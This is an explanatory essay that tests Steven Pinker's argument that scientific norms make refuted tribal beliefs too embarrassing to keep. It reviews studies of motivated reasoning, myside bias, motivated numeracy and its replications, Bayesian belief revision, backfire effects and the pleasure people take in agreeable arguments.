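# Intellectual tribalism and whether the norms of science make wrong beliefs too embarrassing to hold

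## What is the claim about science, embarrassment and tribal belief?

Intellectual tribalism is the habit of judging ideas by whether they suit one's own side. Given the same studies on gun control, supporters and opponents each find the ones that favour their position convincing and look for flaws in the others. Psychologists describe this habit with two overlapping terms. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, and not only by the wish to be accurate. Myside bias is the tendency to search for, weigh and produce evidence in ways that favour what one or one's group already believes.

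If people reason like this, it is not obvious how any group ever gets rid of a false belief that its members like. One hopeful answer is that science manages it collectively, because open criticism and testing make a refuted belief so costly to a person's standing that few will go on defending it. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for versions of this answer since 2018, in a book, essays and interviews. The pieces lie scattered across those texts, and the argument is easier to test with the pieces in order:

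1. People reason for their side.
2. They enjoy arguments that agree with them.
3. The norms of science make a refuted belief costly to defend.
4. So people eventually give wrong beliefs up.
5. Ideas that an institution bars from open discussion escape this process and grow more extreme elsewhere.

The norms of science are the shared expectations that researchers make their claims public and test them, that anyone may criticise a claim, and that nobody judges a claim by who made it. The sociologist Robert Merton drew up the best-known list. Belief revision means changing how confident one is in a claim after meeting new evidence or arguments. Someone who goes from 90% sure to 60% sure has revised a belief without abandoning it. Self-correction is the process by which a scientific field detects its errors and stops relying on them. Much of the trouble with the five-step argument comes from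 confusing belief revision by individuals with self-correction by fields.

### Why a false belief can be sensible to hold

Pinker states the first step of the claim most plainly in *Steven Pinker Loves the Enlightenment*, a 2018 interview with Nick Gillespie for the magazine *Reason*. He says left and right "have become tribes" whose members rate an idea by how well it fits the tribe's other ideas. As evidence, he cites experiments in which people read the results of a made-up trial. They interpret the numbers reasonably well when the trial concerns a skin cream, but when it concerns laws on concealed weapons, they misread the numbers in the direction that favours their tribe.

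In *Why We Are Not Living in a Post-Truth Era*, an essay for *Skeptic* magazine, Pinker (2019) cites the Yale legal scholar Dan Kahan, who found that people who deny human evolution or man-made climate change know as much science as people who accept them, but differ in their politics. If ignorance doesn't cause these beliefs, teaching people more facts won't correct them, which is one reason Pinker looks for a social remedy.

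Kahan's explanation is that some beliefs become badges of membership, which people affirm to express "not what they know but who they are", as Pinker (2018) paraphrases the idea in *Enlightenment Now*. This can be sensible for the individual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad climate policy will cost each citizen 10,000 dollars, and that any one citizen's opinion has a one in ten million chance of deciding the policy. Holding the wrong opinion then costs that citizen a tenth of a cent on average. Losing friends would be much worse. But if everyone reasons this way, the country adopts the bad policy and each citizen loses 10,000 dollars.

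Pinker calls this the "Tragedy of the Belief Commons", after the shared pasture that each herder has a reason to overgraze. Kahan's own phrase in a 2012 paper, the tragedy of the risk perception commons, was narrower. The penalties for a belief depend on a person's community. In the *Skeptic* essay, Pinker says that denying man-made climate change would be "social death" in a modern university, and so would affirming it in a rural Southern or Midwestern community.

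The essay also cites the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby's point that people can prove their loyalty by saying something improbable, but not by saying that rocks fall down, since anyone can say that. If Tooby is right, publicly refuting a belief could make it more useful as a badge of loyalty.

But Kahan's reasoning covers only beliefs that do the holder no harm if they are false. Hunters who are wrong about which burrow holds the armadillo go hungry, whatever their friends think. In a later essay for the magazine *Persuasion*, adapted from a talk of November 2022, Pinker borrows the social psychologist Robert Abelson's distinction between "testable" beliefs, such as whether the paint is wet, and "distal" ones, about remote history, the cosmos or what happens in the Oval Office. Tribal belief flourishes among the distal kind. One way to understand the hope about science is that its norms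 create personal consequences for being wrong about distant things, which ordinary life does not.

The calculation above gives a person a reason to *say* what friends want to hear, but no direct reason to believe it, since a private doubter who recites the approved line keeps the same friends. Perhaps sincere belief is the easiest way to recite convincingly, but that is an extra assumption, and Pinker switches between "affirm" and "believe" in his summaries without marking the change.

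### The pleasure of agreeable arguments

The second of the five steps is the least fully stated. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker compares partisans with sports fans, who seek out information to "enhance the fan experience" rather than to be accurate; the phrase appears in SuperSummary's study guide to the book. He told an interviewer in The New York Times' *Steven Pinker Thinks Your Sense of Imminent Doom Is Wrong* (2021) that people hold beliefs because "they're uplifting, they're empowering, they're good stories".

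The chain of reasoning depends on people enjoying the arguments for a belief, which is not quite the same as enjoying the belief itself. People who read only what pleases them will seldom meet a refutation, and a refutation cannot embarrass people who never read it. So if the effect in the second step is strong enough, people on the losing side will not encounter the refutations that the third step depends on.

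### Rules that make a group more rational than its members

In the 2021 interview, Pinker said that the most powerful way to make people more rational is to give the community rules rather than to concentrate on the people. This is his central idea about science, and it does not involve embarrassment. In the *Persuasion* essay, he explains that each of us is blind to the flaws in our own thinking but rather good at spotting flaws in other people's. So one person proposes a hypothesis, others who have no stake in it (or who have a stake in its failure) look for the fault, and the community tests the claim empirically. Nobody in the process has to be fair-minded. Pinker quotes James Madison on the design of government, "ambition must be made to counter ambition", and finds the same design in courts with opposing lawyers, in a free press and in peer review.

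He says one can tell a good rule from mere etiquette by looking at what the rule rewards and punishes, or at whether communities that follow it tend to say true things. In the New York Times interview, his example of a good new rule is preregistration, where researchers publicly commit to their study plan before they gather data. Psychologists adopted it because the older practice had led them into error. To illustrate the second test, he compares Wikipedia, which he considers about as accurate as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, with Twitter.

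The mechanism works only if some critics don't share the author's bias. Otherwise nobody has a motive to look for the fault, and errors go uncaught despite the rules. Pinker accepts this, and in the *Skeptic* essay he says that such institutions work by creating an arena where "intellectual diversity can undermine authority and conformity". His worry about universities follows from this, since a faculty that agrees about politics has fewer people who would enjoy proving a politically welcome result wrong.

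### Where embarrassment comes in

Pinker uses the language of shame elsewhere, but more guardedly than the five-step version suggests. Asked in 2021 what would get more people to test their own beliefs, he answered that ideally the norms of conversation would change: "Relying on an anecdote, arguing ad hominem — these should be mortifying." In the *Persuasion* essay he says such arguments should be as mortifying as arguing from horoscopes or animal entrails. In *Enlightenment Now* he looks forward to a day when telling a pundit "You're just repeating the left-wing [or right-wing] position" will be "a devastating gotcha". On Joe Rogan's podcast, in the transcript OGJRE's *Steven Pinker*, he hopes for social norms under which only an idiot parrots the party line.

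These are wishes about the future, and they mostly concern bad ways of arguing, so a person could meet the standard and still be wrong, or break it while defending something true. When Pinker discusses the norms of science and false beliefs together, he says that the norms "ought to" reward accurate beliefs and marginalise less accurate ones. He adds, in both the interview and the essay, that nobody can engineer social norms at will. If the third step is read as a description of how science already works, it claims more than Pinker does in these passages and needs its own evidence.

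Pinker comes closest to a mechanism for the fourth step in a passage in *Enlightenment Now* on the "affective tipping point". People who feel their identity is under threat dig in at first, but as counterevidence piles up, their discomfort grows until they give up the opinion. According to Pinker, when this happens depends on the balance between how badly giving up the opinion would damage the holder's reputation and whether the counterevidence is so blatant and public that it has become common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. At an event that the Harvard Institute of Politics described in *Steven Pinker wants to hear your ideas*, Pinker gave the example that a word means what it does because everyone knows that everyone knows its meaning.

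In this passage, concern for reputation keeps wrong beliefs in place. People fear losing the respect of those who matter to them, and for a tribal believer those people are the tribe. That fear can start to work against the belief only when the tribe can no longer pretend not to have seen the evidence. Even a thorough refutation does not achieve that if it appears in a journal the tribe distrusts.

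Pinker's examples of success are public opinion on climate change, which he thought in 2018 was beginning to tip, and a set of beliefs that have died out. People no longer believe in alchemy, unicorns or miasmas (the bad air that doctors once blamed for disease), he says in Rain Taxi's *A New Enlightenment*. The dead beliefs are weak support because neither political camp today treats belief in unicorns as a sign of loyalty. Their disappearance shows that people can give up false beliefs, but it doesn't show whether embarrassment can make them give up a belief their tribe still needs. Pinker also allows that a dogma can disappear because the generation that clings to it dies and the next never takes it up.

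### What happens to ideas that nobody may discuss

The fifth step appears in both the *Reason* interview and the *Skeptic* essay. Pinker told Gillespie that some hypotheses can't be discussed in universities, and that people who come across them elsewhere tend to adopt the most extreme version, thrilled to have found a forbidden truth. His example is someone who finds on the FBI's website that crime rates differ between ethnic groups and concludes that one group is inherently violent. In open discussion, a critic would reply that such rates change and that Irish Americans once had high ones. No one in an online group makes that reply. The *Skeptic* essay describes ideas that "harden and grow more extreme in the absence of critical engagement".

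His evidence in the essay is that he has seen it happen, including to former students. That is an anecdote, and by the standard he set two years later, relying on one should be mortifying. The step may still be true, but it depends on the third step, which is uncertain. If criticism on campus does little to moderate people's views, losing it does little harm to them.

### Stopping believing, stopping saying, stopping relying

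In the fourth step, "giving up" a wrong belief can mean that a person stops believing it, that a person stops saying it, or that a field stops relying on it. In practice, one can happen without the others, and different evidence is relevant to each.

Experiments can test whether people stop believing a claim by recording their confidence in it before and after presenting evidence or arguments. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, whom Pinker cites, showed people clear graphs of rising global temperatures and of the fall in terrorist attacks after the American troop surge in Iraq in 2007, and even partisans shifted their beliefs toward the evidence. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that embarrassment changes beliefs, because a graph can persuade a reader who has no audience to lose face in front of.

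Social pressure most directly affects what people say, and it can do so whether or not what they say is true. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately reject a view but wrongly think that most others accept it. The *Skeptic* essay describes male students at Princeton who mistakenly thought their peers admired heavy drinking and moved towards endorsing the norm themselves. Pinker reports that the sociologist Michael Macy and his colleagues traced such false norms to people punishing dissenters for fear of being punished if they don't. The same punishment that stops people from voicing a refuted belief can therefore also sustain one that hardly anyone holds. Evidence on how social pressure affects what people say comes from surveys of what they keep to themselves and from studies of how colleagues treat scientists who turn out to be wrong, or who admit it.

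People can also say things they don't fully believe. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has pointed out that almost none of the people who said Hillary Clinton ran a child sex ring from a Washington pizzeria called the police. One left the restaurant a one-star review, and one man did arrive with a gun. Pinker suggests that most of the others were expressing disapproval, as if saying "Hillary…Boo!", so a fact-check of the literal claim would have had little belief to correct.

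A field can stop relying on a finding even if its discoverer defends it for life. Two kinds of evidence are relevant to whether a field has done so: replications, which test a published claim again with fresh evidence, and counts of how often later papers still cite a claim after it has failed such a test. Neither shows what any particular scientist privately thinks. A field can also correct itself as scientists retire and others replace them, without anyone feeling embarrassed.

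Pinker's student who falls silent in the seminar but talks freely online still holds the same belief, perhaps more firmly than before. Surveys of campus speech would record the silence. To learn whether such students' views became firmer online or were already firm when they arrived, researchers would have to follow the same people into their online groups and measure their views before and after.

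## Do people bend evidence to fit their side?

Psychologists have tested the first of the five steps, that people reason for their side, far more often than the rest. In a typical experiment, they show the same evidence to people with opposing views and record how each group interprets it. The groups usually interpret it differently. It is harder to say why, because the groups differ in their prior beliefs and the sources they trust, as well as in what they want to be true.

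Why people resist a refutation affects whether embarrassment could change their minds. Those who want to keep the belief might give it up once holding it becomes awkward, but those who distrust whoever produced the refutation see nothing to be embarrassed about.

### Building a case for the answer one wants

Most of this research starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* by the social psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), which distinguishes two kinds of goal. Both influence which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people bring to a problem. People with an accuracy goal want the right conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, and use the methods they think best. People with a directional goal want a particular conclusion and use the methods most likely to produce it.

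A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university may remember the exams she passed more readily than the ones she failed, and work out a theory of why her character suits academic work. Each piece of her reasoning may be sound, but her selection of evidence is biased. She can't see the bias because the memories that would support the opposite conclusion never come to mind. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from two other psychologists.

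But Kunda argues that people can draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. In an experiment she published with B. R. Sherman in 1989, some people read a detailed description of a study finding that caffeine made a serious disease progress faster, and others read a version finding that it slowed the disease down. Heavy caffeine consumers doubted the first version more, and light consumers the second, and the doubters listed fewer strengths in the study's methods. Yet even the doubters rated the strong parts of the methods above the weak parts.

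Kunda also reviewed what makes people more careful. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, participants who expected to justify their judgments to others made fewer of several common mistakes, such as giving too much weight to whatever they heard first in a simulated murder trial. The warning helped only if it came before they saw the evidence. This is the nearest thing in Kunda's review to the discipline that Pinker hopes scientific norms provide. It suggests that expecting criticism improves how people take in evidence but does little to correct a judgment they have already begun to form. Tetlock's participants had no stake in the answer, though, so the experiments don't show that the same warning would restrain a partisan.

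### Two invented studies of the death penalty

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment that later researchers keep returning to. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters of capital punishment and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so that neither side always had the better study. The students then read criticisms of each study and replies to those criticisms, and rated the study on a scale from −8 to 8.

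Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that favoured deterrence an average of 1.5 for quality, and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3. Asked how far their views had moved, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points more hostile. The same mixed evidence had apparently driven the two groups further apart.

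Kunda cites the experiment in support of her account, but noted that one finding points the other way. Students who had seen only a study's result, without the criticisms, all moved towards that result, whatever their starting view. They resisted once the researchers gave them objections. She concluded that people refute unwelcome evidence if they can and otherwise accept it. She also allowed that the students might have rated the unwelcome study lower because their existing beliefs made it seem less plausible.

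The finding that the groups moved apart has not held up well. It rested on the students' own estimates of how much they had changed, and researchers who measured attitudes before and after have mostly not found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often. They argue that some apparent polarisation is people who had no view adopting a moderate one.

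In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, the political scientists Guess and Coppock (2020) point to a more basic flaw in the 1979 experiment. Everyone saw both studies, so there was no comparison group to show what effect either study had. In 2014 they repeated the experiment online with a larger design. They gave 118 people the original mixture and randomly assigned others to see evidence for one side only or evidence that favored neither side.

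The 118 people behaved much as the Stanford students had. Supporters rated the favourable study 3.2 points above the unfavourable one, opponents rated the unfavourable one 2.8 points higher, and both groups again said they had moved apart. But when Guess and Coppock compared the randomly assigned groups, they found that evidence moved people in the direction it pointed, whichever side they started on. Among people with moderate views, each study that favoured deterrence raised belief in it by about 0.25 on a seven-point scale, and each study against it lowered belief by 0.24. Among people with extreme views, the figures were 0.15, which was too small to distinguish from chance, and 0.31. So people can rate a study as badly done and still move towards its conclusion.

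### Looking for arguments and picking them apart

Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, political scientists at Stony Brook University, thought the earlier experiments had been too mild to bring out real partisanship. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), they used arguments about gun control and affirmative action that groups such as the National Rifle Association had published. They ran the experiment twice with students in introductory politics courses, first with 126 and then with 136. They repeatedly told the students to be even-handed, and told them they would have to explain the issue to other students afterwards.

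In one task, each student saw a board of 16 hidden arguments, labelled only by source, and could open eight. Knowledgeable students chose arguments from their own side 70 to 75% of the time. For example, an informed opponent of gun control would typically open six from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. Choosing to read or hear material that agrees with one's views is called selective exposure.

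In the other task the students read four arguments on each side, in random order, and rated their strength from 0 to 100. They rated the arguments for their own position as stronger. Students who knew a lot about politics, or felt strongly about the issue, also spent a quarter to a half longer on the arguments they disagreed with. Taber and Lodge asked the second group to write down their thoughts as well. These students wrote many more comments on the arguments they disagreed with, nearly all of them objections, and accepted the others with less thought. Taber and Lodge call this a disconfirmation bias. It is close to what Kunda's account predicts, since the students worked to justify the conclusion they preferred and didn't simply ignore the opposing arguments.

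They also found polarisation when they measured attitudes before and after the rating task with a six-item scale. On affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third of the students were about 27% more extreme afterwards. Students who had rated the arguments fairly evenly showed no such change. This is better evidence than the 1979 self-reports, but the sample was small and came from one university. Because each student saw arguments from both sides, the experiment also can't show the effect of a single opposing argument.

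Taber and Lodge open by joking that physicists, psychologists and even political scientists like themselves accept findings that confirm their hypotheses and pick apart the ones that don't. They think this makes bad theories last longer in science, but that safeguards such as peer review and double-blind trials stop those theories from winning. This is also Pinker's argument about rules.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

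Knowing more about politics made Taber and Lodge's students more partisan. In the experiment Pinker relies on, Kahan and three co-authors tested whether skill with numbers has the same effect. They compared two explanations of public disputes about science. The first is that people disagree because they understand science poorly and fall back on quick intuitions. The second is that they understand it well enough but use their ability to protect their standing in their group. If the first is right, partisans who are good with numbers should agree with each other more than partisans who are not, and if the second is right, they should agree less.

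Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from a fictional trial. For some, the trial tested a new skin cream, and the table showed how many patients' rashes got better and how many got worse, with and without the cream.

Kahan and his colleagues chose numbers that would mislead a hasty reader. In an invented example, 200 cream users got better and 80 got worse, while 100 non-users got better and 20 got worse. The cream made things worse, since 71% of users improved, against 83% of non-users. A reader who doesn't compare these rates is likely to conclude that the cream works, because more users got better than worse, and more users than non-users got better. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had reduced crime. The researchers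 swapped the column headings at random, so that the right answer favoured the ban for some people and counted against it for others.

Across all versions, 59% of people gave the wrong answer. On the skin-cream version, 75% of the most numerate tenth answered correctly, but fewer than half of the more numerate half did. Pinker's summary that people read the skin-cream numbers reasonably well is true only of that top tenth.

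On the gun ban, only 57% of that top tenth were right, and the mistakes followed party lines. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it supported their side than if it contradicted it. Among partisans with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and his colleagues attribute the larger gap to effort. They argue that people accept the quick answer if it suits them, however good they are with numbers. If it doesn't, they look again, and the numerate ones find the mistake.

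The result became famous because it seems to show that education makes partisanship worse. But the 20-point difference between 45 and 25 had a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points.

### Other researchers repeat the experiment

The difference between people with high and low numeracy has mostly failed to replicate. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) list one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced it, six papers that did not, and three with mixed results. They count a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) as mixed, but other researchers describe it as a failure to replicate.

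Kahan and Peters attributed the early failures to replicate their result to small, unrepresentative samples. So Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people, twice as many as in the original study, from a panel built to represent the American population. One of the original authors had confirmed beforehand that the panel was good enough. Stagnaro's team used the same numbers in the table, and added health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes to gun control.

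People who were better with numbers answered correctly more often, whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, politics if anything had less effect on the more numerate, changing their answers by only 2 points, compared with 19 points for people with below-average numeracy.

The simpler effect held up. Across the five topics, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their side. Smaller studies have had mixed results on how general this is. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) found the effect among 746 Western Europeans reading about immigration, but no more polarisation among the more numerate. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns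 and hydroxychloroquine, and found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans, even though the parties had fought over these subjects for two years.

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, got a result that may explain some of the disagreement. In a preregistered repeat with 1,000 adults, they found no sign of Kahan's effect when they sorted people by political identity, but they did find it when they sorted them by their attitude to the issue. It makes sense that attitude would be the better measure. A Republican who favours gun control has no obvious wish to see a gun ban fail. In their review of the field, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, make the same point about conservatives who support climate policy. (Yu and Opfer also found that drawing the data on number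 lines improved accuracy by 75%, on political and neutral topics alike. Plenty of the error in these experiments is just bad arithmetic.)

Sorting people by attitude creates a new problem, however. People who oppose gun control usually also believe that it doesn't work. Attitude is therefore a better measure of both what people want and what they already believe, so researchers can no longer tell from the experiment which of the two is biasing how people read the evidence.

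### The same pattern with no motive

A person's existing beliefs can legitimately affect how they interpret new evidence. The standard model of belief revision comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability for combining old information with new. It needs only two quantities. The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To revise a belief, a person converts the prior to odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio.

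Suppose one reader thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and another thinks it is 20% likely. Both read a report of a study that supports it. A study like this would have a 60% chance of supporting the claim if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The first reader's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of 92%, and the second reader's rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. Both now think the claim is more likely, and their views are a little closer together.

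Suppose the second reader now doubts the source and thinks there is a 50% chance it would publish this result whatever the truth was. The probability of the report appearing is then 0.8 if the claim is true (half of 1 plus half of 0.6) and 0.6 if it is false (half of 1 plus half of 0.2). The ratio falls to 1.33, and this reader's probability for the claim rises only to 0.25.

| Reader | Prior | Probability of the report if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
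|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Doubter who trusts the source | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Doubter who half suspects the source | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.25 |

The believer and the suspicious doubter start 60 points apart and end 67 points apart after reading the same report, though neither prefers a particular answer. A researcher who saw only their beliefs before and after would probably call this motivated reasoning.

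Readers can also rate an unwelcome study poorly without any motive to reject it. Suppose both readers think a source is equally likely to be reliable (right nine times in ten) or worthless (no better than a coin toss). When the source announces that the claim is true, the believer raises the probability that the source is reliable from 0.50 to 0.60, while the doubter lowers it to 0.34. But the doubter's belief in the claim still rises, from 0.20 to 0.37. Guess and Coppock found the same pattern with the death penalty, where people rated the opposing study lower but still moved towards its conclusion.

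Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most of the evidence on climate opinion is consistent with both motivated reasoning and an honest effort to judge which sources are reliable. In an experiment by Druckman and Toby Bolsen, a message about the scientific consensus increased belief in man-made climate change among Democrats and less informed Republicans, but not among well-informed Republicans. Those Republicans may have rejected the message because it contradicted their views, or they may have already had little confidence in climate scientists and given the message the weight they thought it deserved. Similarly, people who choose news that agrees with them may want comfort, or they may think those outlets are the most reliable, since people tend to trust sources that share their views.

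Researchers disagree about what counts as unbiased. Druckman and McGrath say that someone who aims at accuracy judges evidence without reference to the belief it bears on. By that standard the doubter in the last example is biased, even though the arithmetic is correct. This standard seems too strict, since a physicist who hears that somebody has built a perpetual motion machine is right to trust that person less. Taber and Lodge accept that a well-considered view may deserve more trust than new information from a political opponent. But they object when people distort everything they read until it agrees with them, because such people can never learn they were wrong.

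The Bayesian account has its own gap, because it takes trust as given. If someone distrusts climate scientists because of their conclusions, or because friends distrust them, then motive has already influenced whom that person believes, even though their reasoning from that point on may be sound. An hour-long experiment could not detect this.

Fair-minded revision doesn't guarantee true beliefs either. Druckman and McGrath mention an experiment by Sander van der Linden in which a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory made both liberals and conservatives doubt the scientific consensus. They revised their beliefs in line with what they had seen, as they should under the model, and ended up further from the truth.

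### Telling a wish from a doubt

One way to separate the two explanations is to compare people who share the same beliefs but have different things at stake. In 1987, Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. If heavy consumers were better informed about caffeine, or had seen that it did them no harm, men who consumed a lot should have been sceptical too, but they weren't. The heavy-consuming women were also sceptical only when the article described the risk as serious. This is good evidence that people's wishes affect what they believe, provided that men and women started with the same beliefs about caffeine, as Kunda assumed.

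Another way is to measure people's beliefs and take them into account. Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants where they stood on the topic before showing them the table. People were 6 points more likely to read it correctly when the right answer matched what they already believed. Accounting for this reduced the effect of political side only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Numerate people did not rely on their prior beliefs any more than others did, which is evidence against Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's suggestion that good reasoners do so and that Kahan had mistaken this for loyalty.

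The remaining 8 points are probably the best available estimate of the effect of political side on this task, but some of them may still come from beliefs that the researchers' question didn't measure. Hutmacher and colleagues list how to identify motivated reasoning among the field's open questions, 35 years after Kunda's paper. The experiments make it likely that people bend evidence towards their side. They also suggest that people bend it only modestly when it is in front of them, and that much of what looks like bending is ordinary distrust.

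Druckman and McGrath say that reaching someone with a directional goal, who wants to arrive at a particular conclusion, requires changing that goal or satisfying it some other way. Reaching someone who wants accuracy requires meeting their standards of credibility or changing them. Embarrassment could change a person's goal, but it seems less likely to make them trust a journal.

### Does contrary evidence backfire?

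A more pessimistic possibility is that contrary evidence strengthens the belief it contradicts, which researchers call a backfire or backlash effect. If this were common, open criticism would make refuted beliefs harder to change, which would seriously undermine Pinker's third and fourth steps.

People do sometimes seem to bend evidence to fit their side. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which Jack Zhou showed Republicans one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change, each from a former member of Congress, either a Republican or a Democrat. None of the messages increased support, and three reduced it.

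Distrust alone can't explain a result like that. At most, distrust makes a reader think the report would be just as likely to appear if the claim were false, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves belief where it was. To move backwards, the reader has to think the report is *more* likely if the claim is false. Druckman and McGrath point out that this is possible, since people who overhear a speaker they consider knowledgeable and hostile to their interests may reasonably do the opposite of what the speaker advises. This makes more sense for political messages than for data. A Republican may well think that whatever a Democratic politician urges is bad for Republicans, but it would be odd to think a murder rate is higher because a table lists it as lower.

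Guess and Coppock looked for backlash in three large experiments and found almost none. In one, with about 2,100 participants, some people saw graphs in which states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths and assaults, some saw graphs in which those states had more, and the rest saw neither. In most groups the graphs barely changed opinion, but among people who rated gun control as moderately important, the graphs showing more deaths and assaults cut support for it by about 18 percentage points. The one sign of backlash, among people who thought gun control unimportant, was weak and disappeared once Guess and Coppock corrected for the number of comparisons.

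In another experiment, Guess and Coppock showed people videos for or against raising the federal minimum wage, then 7.25 dollars an hour, and asked what it should be. After adjusting for people's earlier answers, they estimated that a full dose of the favourable videos raised the figure by 1.51 dollars among Democrats and 0.80 among Republicans, while the unfavourable videos lowered it by 1.38 and 1.05. The parties still disagreed afterwards, but each set of videos had moved both in the same direction. The results for the death penalty followed the same pattern. Across all three topics, no group that Guess and Coppock defined by party or ideology moved significantly against the evidence.

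This does not necessarily contradict the polarisation that Taber and Lodge found. A reader who moves three points towards an argument for their own side and one point towards an argument against it ends up two points more extreme after reading both, though neither argument backfired. People who read a balanced set of arguments can therefore drift apart even though each argument moves them in the direction it argues for. It would take lopsided evidence to bring them together, and on many disputed questions the evidence is lopsided.

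In the death penalty experiment, evidence also changed people's beliefs about deterrence more than their support for executions. Each study against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by half a point on the seven-point scale and their support for the death penalty by a quarter of a point. Each study in favour raised liberals' belief in deterrence by 0.30 and their support for executions by 0.01. A liberal who thinks the state should never kill anyone can consistently accept that executions deter murder and still oppose them. So a refutation may correct a factual belief without changing the political position based on it.

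In all of these experiments, the researchers gave contrary evidence to people who had agreed to read it. Outside the laboratory, people mostly choose what they read. When Taber and Lodge let students choose eight arguments to open, the best-informed students chose about two from the other side.

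## Does enjoying arguments we agree with stop us changing our minds?

The second step in the argument is that people enjoy arguments they agree with. This enjoyment would help preserve a false belief only if it led people to choose agreeable material and that choice made them less likely to revise the belief. But people can enjoy agreeable arguments and still read others. A retired union organiser might love left-wing columnists, read the business pages every morning to keep track of her pension, and change her mind about free trade. People can also read narrowly for other reasons, as her neighbour might by reading a single newspaper out of habit without enjoying it.

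There is good evidence that people choose material they agree with. The evidence is weaker on whether they do so for pleasure, and weaker still on whether that pleasure affects what they end up believing.

### What makes a belief pleasant

Economists have usually valued beliefs for how they guide action. For example, believing it will rain is useful because it leads someone to take an umbrella. Molnar and Loewenstein, in *Thoughts and Players*, describe this as a century-long diversion from an older view, in which beliefs about one's own worth or future themselves cause pleasure and pain. On the older view, people can have a reason to keep a belief that is unrelated to whether it is true.

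The neuroscientists Bromberg-Martin and Sharot, in *The value of beliefs*, make a similar case from experiments on humans and animals. They think people value certainty and pleasantness in a belief for their own sake. Monkeys, rats and pigeons, like humans, look for early news of a reward they can do nothing to change, and some will give up part of the reward to get the news. In monkeys, certain neurons respond in much the same way to getting more water than expected and to getting more information than expected. Humans and animals are also often keener to get news that is likely to be good.

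The most relevant evidence in their review on beliefs people already hold is a 2020 experiment by Kappes and colleagues. People became much more confident when they learned someone agreed with them, but only slightly less confident when they learned someone disagreed. Activity in a region of the frontal cortex that helps people adjust their judgments did not track how strongly the other person disagreed.

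How far this carries over to politics is unclear. Much of the research they review concerns personal prospects, such as the chance of getting a job offer, whereas political beliefs are often gloomy. Many people read every day that their opponents are ruining the country, and a taste for cheerful beliefs cannot explain why they would enjoy that. *Miserable But Validated* (Hillman, 2024) starts from this puzzle. Divisive material is often deliberately inflammatory, and existing theories predict that people in a neutral or good mood should find it unpleasant.

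A taste for certainty explains more, since a gloomy article can still make its reader more certain. Economists have also proposed that people want others to share their beliefs, a preference they call belief consonance. On that account, the reader of a gloomy column is pleased to find someone who agrees, and a refutation from outside the group would not spoil that pleasure.

According to Bromberg-Martin and Sharot, people usually revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad, but this difference disappeared when experimenters put them in a threatening setting that caused a stress response. Perhaps the threat of losing face could also make people take unwelcome evidence seriously. But that research was about how people learn about risks to themselves, where accepting bad news doesn't put them at odds with their friends.

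### What a brain scan can show about pleasure

The best-known evidence that partisans enjoy defending their side is a brain-scanning study from the 2004 American presidential election. Westen and colleagues (2006), in *Neural bases of motivated reasoning*, scanned 30 committed partisans while they judged information that threatened their own candidate, the opposing candidate or a neutral figure. Motivated reasoning was associated with activity in regions including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the insula, but not in the regions that earlier researchers had linked to unemotional reasoning tasks. The team concluded that motivated reasoning is a different kind of process from reasoning without an emotional stake.

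The claim about pleasure rests on a later stage of the experiment, described in a cover story by the Association for Psychological Science. The partisans noticed the contradiction but did not let it affect their opinion. When Westen then showed them another slide that offered a way to explain the contradiction away, large areas of the ventral striatum, a deep brain region that responds to rewards, became active. Westen took this to mean that the participants were rewarding themselves. He called such judgments "doubly reinforcing" because they suppress a bad feeling and add a good one.

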